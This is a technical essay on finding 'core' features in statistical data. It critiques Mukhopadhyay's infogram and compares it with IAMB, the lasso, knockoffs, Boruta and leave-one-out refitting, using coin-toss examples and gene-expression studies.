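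Statnikov and Aliferis addressed this by generating artificial data that closely mimic real gene measurements, with sample sizes from 300 to 30,000. If small samples were the whole explanation, the number of equally predictive sets should keep falling as the samples grow. It fell at first, but from 4,500 samples onward it stayed between 160 and 644. This is decent evidence that some of the multiplicity is real, although it can't distinguish perfect substitutes from nearly perfect ones, which are equivalent for most practical purposes. If Z is wrong once in 1,000 tosses, an observer who has Z and two coins makes a mistake about once in 2,000, so even a large table would contain few cases that reveal the need for the missing coin.

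Some researchers use the features common to all boundaries as a guide to causes. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, published in 2026, treats those features as the most plausible causes of survival and the remaining members of the boundaries as a mixture of causes and non-causes. This interpretation requires that the data contain no unmeasured common causes. The remaining members also deserve attention. In the majority example, the boundaries share no features when Z is exact, yet the three coins determine the target.

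#### Why no score avoids the problem

Net information drops to zero when a feature has an exact copy. Wang and Wang prove that any alternative score must lack at least one of three properties that seem reasonable. First, small changes in the probabilities should change the score only slightly. Second, when there is a single Markov boundary, features outside it should score zero. Third, a feature inside that boundary should score at least some positive amount that depends only on the target and the boundary's members, such as the information the feature adds to the other members.

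In the coin example, suppose Z starts as an exact copy of Y. If we add a tiny error to Z, the only boundary is {A, B, C}, so A should score at least 0.5 bits, which is what it adds to B and C. If we instead add a tiny error to the readings of the coins, the only boundary is {Z}, and A should score zero. As both errors shrink, the probabilities approach the same distribution, so a score that changes smoothly would have to be both zero and at least 0.5 bits there.

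Net information still changes smoothly and is still zero outside the boundary, but it no longer guarantees a positive amount. Wang and Wang present their result as one about measures of causal strength, but their three conditions involve only the joint probabilities, so the result applies equally to scores that aren't meant to measure causation.

The two versions of the example also show that measurement quality can decide which set is the core, even when the process that generates Y is the same. The core is the coins if they are accurate and Z is slightly noisy, but it is Z if the noise is in the coins instead.

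### Probabilities and decisions

A Markov boundary holds everything the features reveal about the *probability* of each outcome. Someone who only has to make a yes-or-no decision may need less. Nilsson and colleagues give a simple example with one feature, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a target that is positive with probability

p(y = 1 | x) = x/2.

The feature x is strongly relevant, because the probability of a positive outcome rises steadily from 0 to 50% as x increases. But the probability never exceeds 50%, so the most accurate decision is always "no". If x is spread evenly over its range, that decision is right 75% of the time with or without x, even though x carries 0.090 bits of information about the target.

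Suppose x/2 is the probability that a borrower defaults. A bank that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay will approve every applicant and can ignore x. A bank that sets interest rates by risk needs x, and so does one that rejects anyone with a default risk above 10%. The features a decision needs therefore depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, even though the Markov boundary stays the same.

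Nilsson and colleagues define the *minimal-optimal* set as the features that can change the most accurate possible decision. They prove that in strictly positive distributions every feature in this set is strongly relevant, and the example shows that some strongly relevant features can be outside it. In the majority example the two sets are identical, because each coin can change the majority.

This corrects Kohavi and John's claim that the best possible classifier must use all strongly relevant features and possibly some weakly relevant ones. The x/2 example refutes the part about strongly relevant features. Kohavi and John described strong relevance in words as a loss of classifier performance, but their formula uses probabilities, and the two don't always agree. The part about weakly relevant features is true in general. When Z is an exact copy of Y, every feature is weakly relevant, so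 a classifier has nothing else to use. But this part doesn't hold for strictly positive distributions.

All of this assumes a classifier that can represent any rule. Kohavi and John show that the best features for a restricted type of model can be different. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent fair coin flips, and the target is 1 if X₃ is 1, or if X₁ and X₂ are both 1. All three features are strongly relevant. But if the model can only check whether every feature on a list has a required value, the best model checks X₃ alone and is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other features makes it less accurate.

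### The fewest features or all the relevant ones

The minimal-optimal set suits an engineer who only wants an accurate classifier. Redundant features can even make the classifier less accurate when data are scarce. Nilsson and colleagues simulated ten features in five pairs. In each pair, one feature was a noisy measurement of the target, and the other was a noisy copy of that measurement. Both features are related to the target, but the copy adds no information once the original is known. Simple linear classifiers trained on 10 to 100 cases made fewer errors when they used only the five original measurements, which are the strongly relevant features, than when they used all ten.

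Many biologists want a different list because they study which genes take part in a disease, and a gene can take part even when another gene provides the same information. Nilsson and colleagues call this task the *all-relevant* problem, which is to find every strongly or weakly relevant feature. In the majority example, the all-relevant list contains A, B, C and Z.

The choice matters because the minimal-optimal set favors features that are easy to measure. Nilsson and colleagues give the example of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off and often play a part in cancer. The genes that encode them are often active at such low levels that laboratory equipment picks up mostly noise. A gene that a transcription factor controls may give a much clearer signal and replace the transcription factor's own gene in the set. A biologist who reads the set as a list of the most important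 genes could miss the gene that controls the others.

An all-relevant list doesn't show which features have substitutes. Pfannschmidt and Hammer (2020), in *Sequential Feature Classification in the Context of Redundancies*, therefore propose to find all the relevant features and then sort them into strongly and weakly relevant ones. They define the minimal-optimal set slightly differently from Nilsson and colleagues, as the smallest set with the most information, so it contains every strongly relevant feature. In the x/2 example, they would include x in the set, whereas Nilsson and colleagues would leave it out.

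The all-relevant problem is also much harder. To establish that a feature is strongly relevant, an analyst only has to check whether it adds information to one set, which contains all the other features. A weakly relevant feature might add information to any subset of them, and Nilsson and colleagues prove that there is no general shortcut for checking these subsets. For any subset, they can construct a strictly positive distribution in which the feature adds information to that subset and no other. With 30 other features there are more than a billion subsets to check, so practical methods have to make further assumptions about the data or settle for an approximate answer.

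## The infogram, a diagram that separates core features from imitators

Mukhopadhyay's infogram, short for "information diagram", is a tool for exposing imitators like Z. It plots an estimate of each feature's net information against an ordinary importance score.

### Estimating net information with two classifiers

Mukhopadhyay estimates net information with a classifier, a model that outputs a probability for each possible outcome:

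1. Choose a type of classifier. Mukhopadhyay uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.
2. Fit it once with all the features and once with all of them except Xⱼ.
3. For each case, look up the probability that each fitted model assigned to the outcome that actually occurred.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and average it over all cases.

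As a formula, with n cases and yᵢ as the outcome of case i, the estimate is

Ĉⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ P̂(yᵢ | all features) / P̂(yᵢ | all features except Xⱼ) ].

The logarithm is positive when Xⱼ made the true outcome look more likely and negative when Xⱼ made it look less likely. A table with 50 features requires 51 fitted models.

Suppose both models have learned the exact probabilities in the majority example, and Xⱼ is coin A. Half the time B and C agree, so both models give the true majority a probability of 1 and the log ratio is 0. When B and C differ, the model with A still gives a probability of 1, but the model without A has to rely on Z. If Z is right, the log ratio is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152. If Z is wrong, it is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322. The average is

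0.5 × (0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322) = 0.234 bits,

which matches the net information calculated from entropies. About 70% of this total comes from the 5% of tosses in which B and C differ and Z is wrong. In a table of 500 tosses, that is roughly 25 rows, so the estimate depends heavily on a few cases.

A more serious weakness is that the formula evaluates the models on the same cases used to fit them. Flexible models can partly memorize the outcomes in those cases, so a useless feature will seem informative if it helps them memorize. And if both models have memorized nearly all the outcomes, both probabilities will be close to 1, and even an essential feature will seem to add nothing.

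Mukhopadhyay also provides a significance test, a *bootstrap*, which compares the estimate with those expected if Xⱼ added nothing. The analyst uses the probabilities from the model without Xⱼ to draw an artificial outcome for every case, so Xⱼ has no net information in the artificial data. The analyst then repeats the whole estimate on these data. After perhaps 500 rounds of drawing and estimating, the p-value is the share of artificial estimates at least as large as the real one.

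In the exclusive-or example with 500 cases, the average p-value was almost zero. With an unrelated target, it was 0.82. A well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 there, so this one was too conservative, at least in this example. The infogram uses a fixed cutoff instead of the p-values.

### From estimates to a diagram

The analyst divides each net-information estimate by the largest one and uses the result as the feature's height in the diagram. The horizontal position is a relevance score, also scaled so that the highest is 1. In Mukhopadhyay's examples this score comes from the boosted trees. A feature's score increases whenever a tree splits the cases on it, and increases more if the split separates the classes well.

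The horizontal axis describes one fitted model, and a feature that is useful only in combination with others can score highly on it, so it is not quite a measure of predictive relevance. The vertical axis estimates a property of the data.

The analyst discards features that score below 0.1 on either axis, which lie in an L-shaped strip along the left and bottom edges. Imitators fall at the bottom right because they have high relevance but little net information. Features outside the L count as core. Mukhopadhyay does not derive the 0.1 cutoff.

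For the majority example, with exact probabilities and mutual information as the relevance score, Z has a relevance of 1 and a height of 0. Each coin has a relevance of 0.189 / 0.531 = 0.36 and a height of 1. The infogram correctly keeps the three coins and discards Z.

### A simulated imitator

Mukhopadhyay's main demonstration uses 500 simulated cases with 50 features. The first 49 are independent and follow a standard bell curve, but only two of them affect the target. The log-odds of a positive outcome, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a negative one, are

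3 sin(X₁) − 2X₂.

The last feature is a noisy mixture of the same two:

X₅₀ = 2X₁ − X₂ + noise.

X₅₀ has no influence on the target and adds no information about it once X₁ and X₂ are known, but it's an excellent predictor on its own. If the noise has a variance of 2, as Mukhopadhyay's notation suggests, X₅₀ has a correlation of 0.76 with the log-odds, compared with 0.65 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. That would make it a better predictor than either of the features it imitates, much as Z is a better predictor than either coin.

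The boosted trees gave high importance to X₁, X₂ and X₅₀ and almost none to the other 47 features. This ranking identifies the useful predictors but can't show which of the three is redundant. In the infogram, X₅₀ fell in the bottom strip, leaving only X₁ and X₂ as core features.

The result depends on the noise. Without it, X₅₀ equals 2X₁ − X₂ exactly, and any two of the three features determine the third. For example, X₁ is half the sum of X₂ and X₅₀. All three then have zero net information, as do the 47 irrelevant features. The same thing happens to the coins when Z is an exact copy of the majority.

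An infogram would not reveal this, because it divides every estimate by the largest one. Suppose estimation error alone produced estimates of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001 bits for the three features. After division, their heights would be 1, 0.75 and 0.25, and all three would count as core. Unless every estimate is zero, the feature with the largest estimate always has a height of 1, so the diagram looks much the same whether that feature adds half a bit or almost nothing.

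The choice of classifier can also affect the estimate. Decision trees split on one feature at a time, so they can only approximate a sum such as X₂ + X₅₀ in steps. Boosted trees would probably do somewhat worse without X₁, even though the other two features contain all its information. The estimate would then partly measure how hard it is for trees to use the remaining features.

### The shielding effect

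This can also cause trouble when features are imperfect substitutes. Mukhopadhyay points out that a highly correlated surrogate among the known features can drastically shrink a conditional mutual information estimate, and calls this the *shielding effect*. The warning appears in a discussion of fairness tests, where the remedy is to condition only on features that have already passed a separate check. The core infogram has no such remedy because it conditions on every other feature, including surrogates.

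A variation on the coin example shows how much damage this can do. It replaces Z in the table with A′, a copy of coin A that is wrong 1% of the time. An observer who knows A′, B and C needs A only when B and C differ, and even then A′ is almost always right. The net information of A is therefore 0.5 × H(0.01) = 0.040 bits.

| Feature | Net information | Height in the infogram |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 bits | 0.08 |
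| A′ | 0 bits | 0 |
| B | 0.500 bits | 1 |
| C | 0.500 bits | 1 |

Both A and A′ fall below the cutoff, so the infogram keeps only B and C, which predict the majority with 75% accuracy. Keeping A as well would give 100%, and keeping A′ instead would give 99.5%. The method was supposed to remove the redundant copy, A′, but it also removes the original, A. The numbers in the table are exact, so estimation error isn't the cause, and the data core is unique and consists of A, B and C. With a 0.1 cutoff, the infogram drops A whenever the error rate of its copy is below about 1.3%.

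If a surrogate lowers the net information of all the core features equally, the division hides the drop. For example, as Z becomes more accurate, the net information of the three coins shrinks toward zero, but their heights all stay at 1. The danger is greatest when some core features have close surrogates and others have none.

### Logic puzzles and cell nuclei

Mukhopadhyay tried the infogram on the MONK's problems, three artificial classification tasks from 1991 with six features each. Their rules are public, so one can check the infogram's selections. In the first problem, the target is positive if X₁ equals X₂ or if X₅ is 1, and the infogram correctly picked out X₁, X₂ and X₅. In the second, the target is positive if exactly two of the six features have their first value, so all six matter, and the infogram kept them all.

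The third problem is less clear-cut. The target is positive if X₅ = 3 and X₄ = 1, or if X₅ is not 4 and X₂ is not 3, apart from some deliberate errors in the data. The infogram kept X₂ and X₅ but missed X₄, which also belongs to the core. X₄ only matters when X₅ and X₂ are both 3, which happens in one of every 12 combinations. Its exact net information is about 0.08 bits, or 12% of the largest value, so a small error could push it below the cutoff. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, which many analysts would accept.

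The Wisconsin breast cancer data, a more realistic example, contain 569 samples of malignant and benign cells. The 31 features in Mukhopadhyay's analysis come from images of the cell nuclei. The infogram identified four core features, three of which had not ranked among the top predictors. Mukhopadhyay then fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to get the log-odds, and dropped one of the four features using a standard selection criterion. With the remaining three, the model was 96.5% accurate on random test sets, compared with 95–97% for much more complex models.

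The result is good for a model with three features, but the core and imitator labels are harder to defend. Mukhopadhyay's regression output lists radius among the core features, while the infogram marks perimeter and area as imitators. All three measure the size of the same nuclei. For a perfect circle, the perimeter is 2πr and the area is πr², so each determines the other two. If the nuclei were perfect circles and the measurements exact, none of the three would have any net information.

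Real nuclei aren't perfect circles, so radius, perimeter and area don't carry exactly the same information. The small differences, along with measurement error and how the boosted trees are fit, determine which measurement lands above the cutoff. The infogram shows that a model doesn't need all three, but not that radius has a link to the cancer that perimeter and area only imitate. A regression with perimeter in place of radius would probably do about as well.

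### The two-gene model for prostate cancer

Mukhopadhyay analyzed the expression of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without it. Boosted trees picked the 50 most important genes, and an infogram identified five of those as core. Mukhopadhyay then replaced each expression value with its rank among the 102 men and fitted a decision tree to the five genes. The tree used only two of them, numbers 1627 and 2327.

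The two-gene tree averaged over 95% accuracy across 100 random test sets, each containing 20% of the men. Mukhopadhyay reports only 75% for boosting with all 6,033 genes. The lasso, a regression method that drops features by shrinking their weights to zero, reached about 78% with 70 genes and never selected either gene in the tree. From these results, Mukhopadhyay recommends the pair as robust prognostic markers that could help doctors choose a drug. But a prognosis is a forecast of how a disease will develop, and these data only compare men who have cancer with men who don't.

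A t-test, which compares average expression in the two groups, ranks gene 1627 only 5,383rd and gene 2327 only 1,228th. These rankings don't justify Mukhopadhyay's conclusion that no method that scores genes one at a time could find these two, because a t-test only compares averages. A tree with two decision points can't classify 95% of these men correctly unless one of its cuts, used alone, gets about 70% of them right. At least one of the genes must therefore differ between the groups in a way that doesn't show up in the averages.

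#### Selection bias

In the journal article, Mukhopadhyay selects the genes in the first step and introduces the random test sets in the fifth, and does not describe selecting genes again for each split. If the selection used all 102 men, the test sets were not independent, because data from the men in them had already influenced the choice of genes.

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) explains why selecting genes on the full sample makes a model look better than it is. Among thousands of genes, some will match the outcomes in a small sample partly by chance. Selection on the full sample favors genes whose chance matches include the cases later used for testing. Fitting the final model on the training cases alone doesn't undo this, because the test cases have already influenced which genes the model can use.

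One of the studies they criticized had used this design. Xiong and colleagues had selected two or three genes using all their tissue samples, then split the samples at random 200 times to measure accuracy. Ambroise and McLachlan examined the problem on two of the same datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes, the other with 72 leukemia samples and 7,129 genes. When they chose three genes from the full data and then tested models on one held-out sample at a time, the error rates were 6.5% for colon cancer and 0% for leukemia.

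They then divided the samples into ten parts, held out each part in turn, and selected the genes again using the other nine. The estimated error rates rose to about 15% and 5%. With so many candidate genes, each new selection usually shares at most a few genes with the original, so the procedure tests the selection method rather than one particular list.

Researchers kept making the mistake after this. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (2006) calls it an "information leak" and cites a fairly large number of publications whose results still suffered from it.

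However, selection bias probably doesn't fully explain the two-gene tree's accuracy. There are about 18 million pairs of genes to search, with thousands of possible trees for each pair. Yet if gene expression were unrelated to cancer, the chance that any of these trees would classify at least 97 of the 102 men correctly would be less than one in a billion. Assuming the reported accuracy is right, the genes reflect some real difference between the two groups in this study. But the best of many candidates usually performs worse on new patients, and the published figures aren't enough to tell how much worse.

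#### Other results on the same men

The comparison with boosting is weaker still. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, analyzed the same 102 men and 6,033 genes. He fitted several kinds of model to half of the men and tested them on the other half. He also tried a different split, in which he fitted random forests and boosted trees to the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested them on those with the highest. (A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on the outcome.)

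| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, split by ID number |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98% | 76% |
| Boosted trees | 96% | 73% |
| Neural network | 84–86% | not reported |
| Support vector machine | 78% | not reported |

The random forest's 98% was close to its typical result. Over 100 random splits, it most often made two errors in 51, which is 96% accuracy. Boosting also reached 96%, even though Efron fitted it to fewer men than Mukhopadhyay did, so Mukhopadhyay's figure of 75% looks like the result of poor settings rather than a limit of the method. If the two-gene tree's own accuracy isn't inflated, it is simpler than a properly fitted complex model and about as accurate on these data, but it no longer has a large advantage in accuracy.

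The split by ID number raises a different concern. Efron suspects that the study enrolled the men roughly in the order listed and that its methods changed slightly over time. Random splits hide such changes because they put early and late patients in each half. He writes that he would worry about recommending the random forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer. Mukhopadhyay tested the two-gene tree only on random splits, so the same doubt applies to it.

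Efron also found that the most important genes were easy to replace. His random forest used 348 of the 6,033 genes. When he deleted all 348 and fitted a new forest, it made no errors on the test half. The new forest used 364 other genes, and when he deleted those as well, a third forest made only one error.

These three forests had no genes in common, which limits the net information of any gene. Each gene can belong to only one forest, so without it the other two still predict the diagnosis with an error rate of about 2% or less. An error rate of 2% leaves at most H(0.02) = 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so by this rough measure, based on only 51 test cases, no gene can add more than 0.14 bits to all the others. Genes 1627 and 2327 may make a compact and useful pair, but Mukhopadhyay's description of them as core "driver" genes suggests that they are much harder to replace than any gene in these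 data can be.

Mukhopadhyay's other genetic example, which covers four types of childhood tumor, had a separate test set from the start. The data include 2,308 genes, with 63 training samples and 25 test samples. Mukhopadhyay used an infogram to select five core genes, and a tree with three decision points classified 95% of the test cases correctly. This design is sounder if the genes were selected using only the training samples, but each error in such a small test set changes the accuracy by several percentage points.

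### The H2O implementation

The machine-learning company H2O.ai has added the infogram to its software. According to *Admissible Machine Learning*, the default classifier is gradient boosting and the default cutoff is 0.1 on both axes. The software calculates the scores from the training data unless the user supplies separate validation data or turns on cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. A user can compare the scores from training data with those from held-out data to see whether memorization has distorted the scores. The output also includes the raw estimate for each feature, so the user can check whether the largest value is close to zero.

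By default, the software ranks all features by importance and evaluates only the top 50. The manual for the R version, *H2O Infogram*, lists the same setting. Mukhopadhyay made the same cut in the prostate analysis, reasoning that the remaining genes would fall inside the L. For relevance, that is reasonable if the lower-ranked features do score below 0.1.

But the cut also changes the vertical axis, because net information now measures what a feature adds to the other 49 rather than to the whole table. A feature can look unique even if the dropped feature in 51st place makes it redundant. The cut can also help by accident. In the example with the near-copy of coin A, dropping A′ beforehand would raise A's net information from 0.040 to 0.5 bits and put A back in the core.

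The documentation also notes, without giving a reason, that "Infogram should not be used to remove correlated columns." This seems to conflict with the same page's claim that working with correlated features is one of the infogram's main advantages. The coin example provides a reason for the note. An analyst who wants to remove some correlated features wants to keep one from each group, but an infogram can discard the whole group. It works best on imitators like X₅₀, which are noisy enough to leave the core features with plenty of information of their own.

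Independent evaluations are scarce, if any exist. Mukhopadhyay lists H2O.ai as an affiliation in the journal article, and the company's documentation largely repeats the article's claims, so neither counts as an outside test. A useful test would simulate data with a known core, add surrogates of increasing accuracy, and count how often the infogram discards both a core feature and its surrogate.

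## Other ways to find a core set, and their limits

Long before the infogram, researchers had several ways to look for a core set. They could grow and shrink a set of candidates, fit a penalized linear model called the lasso, compare each feature with a synthetic stand-in, or leave a feature out and refit the model. Each method provably works under certain assumptions but can fail in fairly ordinary cases.

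### Growing and shrinking a candidate set

*Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov, 2003) describes an algorithm called Incremental Association Markov Blanket (IAMB). Like the later procedure of Wollstadt and colleagues, it first builds a set by repeatedly adding the most informative remaining feature, then removes any feature that adds nothing to the rest. In the majority example, it also adds Z first and removes it at the end.

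An older algorithm, Grow-Shrink, ranks the features once, by how strongly each is associated with the target on its own. IAMB ranks them again after every addition. This affects features like the heart recording, which corrects a contaminated recording of brain activity but has no association with the target by itself. Grow-Shrink tests it near the end, when the set may already contain many superfluous features, while IAMB can add it right after the brain recording.

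Superfluous features make the tests less reliable by enlarging the set. With ten yes-or-no features in the set, a test has to compare cases within 1,024 groups, and a table of 500 rows averages less than one case per group.

The proof that IAMB finds the Markov boundary assumes reliable tests and a property called *faithfulness*, which is defined using a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram with arrows pointing to each variable from the variables it directly depends on. The arrows imply some conditional independencies, and the data are faithful to the network if they contain no others.

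Exclusive-or is unfaithful because the arrows from both coins to the target imply that each coin is associated with it, yet neither is on its own. IAMB would therefore return an empty set. Tsamardinos and colleagues used this example to correct the published proof that Grow-Shrink works whenever the Markov boundary is unique.

The majority example is also unfaithful. Under faithfulness, the arrow from Y to Z implies that Z stays informative about Y whatever else an observer knows, but knowing the three coins makes Z redundant. IAMB still gets the right answer, so faithfulness is sufficient but not necessary. Faithfulness is also hard to verify, and Tsamardinos and colleagues did not check it even for the simulated networks in their experiments.

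Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a useless feature will look useful by luck. *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* proposes an algorithm that runs fewer tests. After each addition, it drops every feature that currently shows no information about the target. A second run starts from the set already selected and reconsiders the dropped features, so the heart recording could still be selected. With faithful data and perfect tests, two runs are enough to find the Markov boundary, but more may be needed if some variables in the network are unmeasured. In experiments, the algorithm needed 10 to 100 times fewer tests than ordinary forward selection and led to similarly accurate models.

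#### Listing several boundaries with TIE*

These algorithms return one set even when several are equally informative. Statnikov and colleagues describe TIE*, an algorithm that continues the search. Suppose Z is an exact copy of the majority. IAMB adds Z, finds that no coin provides more information, and stops with {Z}. TIE* deletes Z from the table and searches again, which yields {A, B, C}. It keeps this set because the three coins together are as informative as Z. If it then also deletes coin A, the search finds only B and C, which provide half a bit, so it rejects them.

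These repeated searches take time. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, present an alternative that was often orders of magnitude faster and found similar sets. They also question the common practice of judging a selection method by whether it picks the same features from different samples. When several sets are equally good, even a perfect method that returns only one of them can look unstable.

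They suggest calling a feature *indispensable* if it belongs to every solution, *replaceable* if it belongs to only some, and *redundant* if it is informative in some context but belongs to none. These labels depend on the definition of a solution. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos define a solution as a sufficient set of the smallest possible size. If Z is exact, {Z} is the only solution, so the three coins that determine the target count as redundant.

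### The lasso and the irrepresentable condition

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, predicts the target with a weighted sum of the features. It chooses the weights βⱼ that minimize

½ × (mean squared error) + λ × Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls all the weights toward zero and makes many of them exactly zero. The features with nonzero weights form the selected set.

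It would be natural to expect the lasso to drop an imitator, which adds nothing to the core features and costs something to include. In 2006 Peng Zhao and Bin Yu showed when this expectation holds. Suppose the target really is a weighted sum of core features plus noise, and all features have the same variance. For each feature j outside the core, find the weighted sum of core features that best predicts it, and call the weights bⱼₖ. Let sₖ be +1 if core feature k raises the target and −1 if it lowers it. The *irrepresentable condition* requires that

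|Σₖ bⱼₖ sₖ| < 1

for every feature j outside the core. If it holds with some margin, the lasso can find exactly the right features in a large enough sample. If the sum exceeds 1 for some feature, the lasso can't do so reliably, however large the sample.

This happens because the penalty makes the core weights too small, which leaves part of the core features' effect in the prediction errors. At the lasso's solution, each core feature's covariance with those errors has size exactly λ and the same sign as the feature's effect. A feature outside the core then has a covariance of λ × Σₖ bⱼₖ sₖ with the errors. The lasso gives weight to any feature whose covariance would otherwise exceed λ, so it gives weight to the imitator when the sum is above 1.

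The coins can illustrate this if the target is the sum of the three coins, each recorded as +1 or −1, instead of their majority. Z remains a copy of the majority with a 10% error rate, and it's still redundant given the coins. The best weighted sum for predicting Z gives each coin a weight of 0.4. The total is 1.2, which violates the condition. With exact probabilities, the lasso selects these features:

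| Penalty λ | Selected features |
|---|---|
| above 1.2 | none |
| 0.87 to 1.2 | Z |
| between 0 and 0.87 | Z, A, B and C |

No positive penalty selects the three coins alone. Z would satisfy the condition only if its error rate were above one in six.

A small penalty does little damage. At λ = 0.1, Z has a weight of 0.04 and each coin has 0.88, so an analyst could reasonably discard Z. But noisy data need a larger penalty, and as λ increases, Z's weight rises and the coins' weights fall.

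An imitator combines several core features in the directions of their effects, so it predicts well and tends to violate the condition. Mukhopadhyay's simulated imitator, X₅₀, would also violate it, with a total of about 1.13, if the target were linear in X₁ and X₂ and the noise had a variance of 2.

Removing the penalty doesn't help either when the target isn't a weighted sum. If the target is the majority itself, ordinary least squares gives Z a weight of 0.38 and each coin 0.35. Z gets a weight because a weighted sum of the coins can't equal the majority exactly, and Z makes up part of the difference.

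### Synthetic stand-ins

Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced *model-X knockoffs* in 2018. Their method creates a synthetic stand-in, called a knockoff, for every feature and checks whether the real feature is more useful than its knockoff. A knockoff should relate to the other features as the original does, but have no link of its own to the target. For a single feature, an analyst can make one by drawing a value from the feature's distribution given all the other features, without looking at the target.

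In the majority example, a stand-in for Z equals the majority of the coins with probability 0.9. The stand-in agrees with Y exactly as often as Z does, so Z has no advantage over it.

Coin A does agree with Y more often than its stand-in, 75% of the time compared with 66%. When B and C agree, A and its stand-in are each equally likely to take either value. When B and C differ, each equals Z with probability 0.9. A does better because it contains information about Y that B, C and Z don't.

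Testing all the features together requires a stricter condition. Swapping any group of features with their stand-ins must leave the joint distribution of all features and stand-ins unchanged. The analyst fits a model to the features and stand-ins together, often a lasso, and subtracts each stand-in's importance score from that of the original. If a feature has no net information, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features have large positive ones. For a chosen error rate q, the method finds the smallest threshold t such that

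(1 + number of differences ≤ −t) / (number of differences ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects the features whose difference is at least t.

Candès and colleagues proved that the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features is then at most q. A false discovery here is a feature with zero net information, so an imitator counts as an error no matter how well it predicts. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the target. But it has limits:

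- It concerns the average over repeated datasets, so any one list may contain a larger share of errors.
- It covers only wrong inclusions, and a method that never selected anything would satisfy it.
- It assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features, which in practice usually means estimating it.

The method can miss the whole core when the core is small. If all three coins have large positive differences and no feature has a large negative one, the ratio is 1/3, or 1/4 if Z also has a large positive difference by chance. Both ratios are above an error rate of 10% or 20%, so at those rates the method will select nothing from this table, even with a million rows. Candès and colleagues also describe a test that avoids this problem by comparing one feature with many stand-ins.

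### Leaving a feature out and refitting

The most direct method is to remove a feature, refit the model and see how much worse it predicts new cases. Removing a coin lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to 95%, because the missing coin matters only when the other two differ, and in those cases Z is wrong 10% of the time. Removing Z doesn't lower it. The method also works for exclusive-or, where removing either coin lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

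Nilsson and colleagues prove that, in strictly positive distributions, this method finds the features that affect the most accurate decision, given a large enough sample. The learning algorithm must approach the best possible classifier as it gets more data, and the cutoff must be smaller than the smallest real loss of accuracy. Any cutoff below 5 percentage points would work for the coins. The smallest loss is normally unknown, so the proof covers a cutoff that shrinks as the sample grows.

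They also tried the method on six standard datasets, setting the cutoff to zero and testing on 100 held-out cases from each. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, it kept 7 of 30 features and had a test error of 9%, compared with 8% using all 30. It did not raise the error significantly on any dataset, although a test on 100 cases can detect only fairly large differences.

Close substitutes cause the most trouble. If Z has an error rate of 1%, removing a coin lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. That is two or three errors in 500 test cases, and about one in 12 test sets of that size would contain none.

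If Z is exact, every feature seems dispensable, so the usual solution is to remove one, refit, and then consider the next. The result depends on the order. If we remove Z first, removing any of the three coins lowers accuracy by 25 points, so all three stay. If we remove a coin first, we can also remove the other two, leaving only Z.

### Boruta keeps imitators on purpose

The methods described so far are meant to exclude imitators. Boruta, which Miron Kursa and Witold Rudnicki published in 2010, is meant to find *all* relevant features, so it should keep the imitators.

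Boruta adds a shuffled copy of every feature to the table and fits a random forest to the originals and copies. It keeps the features that score reliably higher than the shuffled copies over many repetitions. Shuffling breaks a feature's connection with both the target and the other features. A shuffled Z agrees with Y only half the time, whereas its knockoff agrees 90% of the time. Z therefore easily beats its shuffled copy, although it has no advantage over its knockoff. If Boruta keeps a feature, that is evidence that the feature is relevant, but it doesn't show that the feature belongs to the core.

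Pfannschmidt and Hammer combine Boruta with leaving features out. Because random forests differ slightly from one fit to the next, they estimate a normal range for the error to judge which changes are meaningful. They add a shuffled feature to the table, refit the forest and record its error, repeating this at least 50 times. A feature counts as strongly relevant if the error falls outside that range when the feature is removed.

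They also found that when every tree in a forest can use all the features, the forest tends to give one member of a correlated group a high score and the others low scores. They therefore let each tree in Boruta use only 10% of the features, which spreads the scores more evenly, but they do the opposite to find a small set without redundancy.

### Why no test works for all continuous data

To decide whether a feature belongs to the core, an analyst has to judge whether it adds information to the others, and there is a limit to how well any statistical test can do this. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) consider tests of whether X and Y are conditionally independent given S, where S is continuous. Suppose a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are conditionally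 independent. Shah and Peters prove that the test will also detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, so it does no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

Ordinary independence is easier to test than conditional independence. An analyst can shuffle X many times and check whether the association in the real data is unusually strong compared with the shuffled data. Testing conditional independence this way would require shuffling X among cases with the same value of S, but if S is continuous, no two cases share a value.

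The distant decimal places of S could encode the value of X. X would then add nothing for someone who knows S exactly. But the analyst doesn't know the code and never sees the same S twice, so the table can look just like one in which X has information of its own. If S takes only a few values, the analyst can test within each group, and the theorem doesn't apply. This is true of the coins, because A, B and C have only eight combinations.

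This doesn't contradict the proof by Nilsson and colleagues. For each distribution they consider, the method is eventually right as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. It also doesn't contradict the knockoff guarantee, because knockoffs assume that the distribution of X given S is known, and Shah and Peters point out that conditional independence becomes testable in that case.

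Any claim to have found the core of a table with continuous features depends on an assumption about how the data arose. The assumption may be reasonable, but readers need to know what it is. A small p-value doesn't remove the need for the assumption, because the p-value is valid only if the assumption holds.

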